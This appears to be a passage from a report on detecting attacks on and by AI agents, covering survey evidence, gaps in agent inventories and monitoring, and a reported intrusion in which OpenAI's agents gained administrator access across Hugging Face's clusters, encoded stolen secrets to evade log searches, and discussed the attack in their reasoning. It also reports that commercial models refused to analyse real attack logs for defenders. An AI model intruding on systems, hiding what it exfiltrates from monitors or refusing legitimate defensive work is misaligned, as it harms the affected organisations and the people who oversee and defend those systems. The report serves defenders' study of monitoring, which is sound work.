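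Neither result measures a detection gap, because defenders may have detected an attack even if the intruder completed it. Suppose a typical intrusion takes ten days in January and one day in December. If defenders need five days to notice it in January and half a day in December, they detect it halfway through in both months. If they still need five days in December, they notice it four days after the intruder has finished. Attack capability grows equally in both cases. To distinguish between them, a researcher would have to measure detection times over the same period and for the same kind of target.

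The Hugging Face attack shows how little time defenders may have. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked servers, in under 13 hours. A team that reviewed its alerts once a day could easily have missed the whole escalation. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents increase the number of routes an attacker can try and the amount of evidence defenders must interpret.

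### What surveys measure

We can't know how many organisations could detect an attack on or by their agents without knowing what those organisations record. Vendor surveys are a common source on this subject, but they often cover other topics instead.

NHI Management Group, which sells training in this field, argues in *What breaks when AI agent tool use is monitored only* that seeing tool calls without their context is not enough. In support, it cites the 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey, in which 70% of organisations said that AI systems receive more access than a person doing the same job, and 44% had policies for managing AI agents.

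The argument is reasonable, but the figures do not support it, because a company can have either a written policy or detailed logs without the other. NHI Management Group also does not give the sample size, the survey's sponsor or the exact questions, so a reader cannot judge whether the respondents were typical. The figures therefore do not show that 56% of organisations do not monitor their agents.

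A more useful survey question would be whether an organisation could list the tool calls a particular agent made last month, with their arguments. Some respondents would answer yes without having tried, so asking them to produce one such record would be a better test.

### Agents missing from the inventory

Vendors' accounts of their own systems are more informative, although the vendors also have products to sell. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that when the software company Datadog examined its internal agents, it found some agents and other AI applications sending requests straight to providers such as OpenAI instead of through an AI gateway. An inventory drawn only from gateway traffic would have missed them.

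Datadog, which sells a product that finds such applications, does not report how many it found or what share they made up. Its finding is still good evidence that the problem exists, since a single case is enough to show that.

For example, a hypothetical company runs 200 agents, and 150 of them use its gateway. A detector at the gateway has 90% recall, and nothing monitors the other 50 agents. If all agents are equally likely to be attacked, the company detects 67.5% of attacks. If the unmonitored agents are twice as likely to be attacked, perhaps because nobody has reviewed their permissions, the company detects 54%. The detector's reported recall would still be 90% in both cases because it excludes attacks on the unmonitored agents.

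Some monitoring products can cover only agents that already produce suitable records. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, Google's detector works only with agents that are built with a recent version of its Python toolkit, run on its own service, store their logs in the United States, and record the text of prompts and responses. Agents that do not meet these conditions do not appear in the list of agents a customer can choose to monitor, so a short list may mean that the customer has few agents or that most of them do not qualify. The detector analyses the listed agents only after the customer switches the analysis on.

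Incomplete records also make attribution harder. Levine and colleagues note that when an agent uses a developer's credentials, the service it contacts may record only that the developer's token was used to read customer data. An investigator then cannot tell whether the developer or the agent made the request. Recording the two identities separately would solve this problem and help with honest mistakes as well as attacks.

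A company's records can miss what an agent does, even if the agent is in the inventory. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious skill sent out a credential before the skill's text reached the model. The model later refused to run the skill, so the defence would have appeared to work to anyone who checked only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Faster detection and analysis

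Other evidence suggests that defenders can keep up in at least some settings. PyPI withdrew each altered release of Microsoft's agent toolkit within about half an hour. Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by hundreds of agents within two and a half days, most of which fell on a weekend.

AI helped with that response. A language model sorted Hugging Face's security alerts, and the company says that correlating those signals revealed the attack. Its investigators then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which they estimate took hours instead of the usual days. No team did the same analysis by hand for comparison, so it is uncertain how much time the agents saved, but reading that many events manually would clearly have been slow.

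The intruding agents had encoded much of the data they sent, and noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators could read the rest once they had worked out the encoding. A company that stopped after the first search would have left most of the stolen credentials in use.

The investigators' first attempt failed because the commercial models they tried refused to process real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one.

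OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool use. It says that if its current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since Wijk and colleagues found that the agents openly discussed the attack in their reasoning. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and it gives no false-positive rate.

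That rate matters because OpenAI now also expects its staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the scanning that staff allowed to continue on 27 June might have ended the test if the monitor had rated it severe. The rule would also interrupt legitimate work whenever staff could not resolve a false alarm in time. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 20,000 harmless runs would produce about 20 false alarms.
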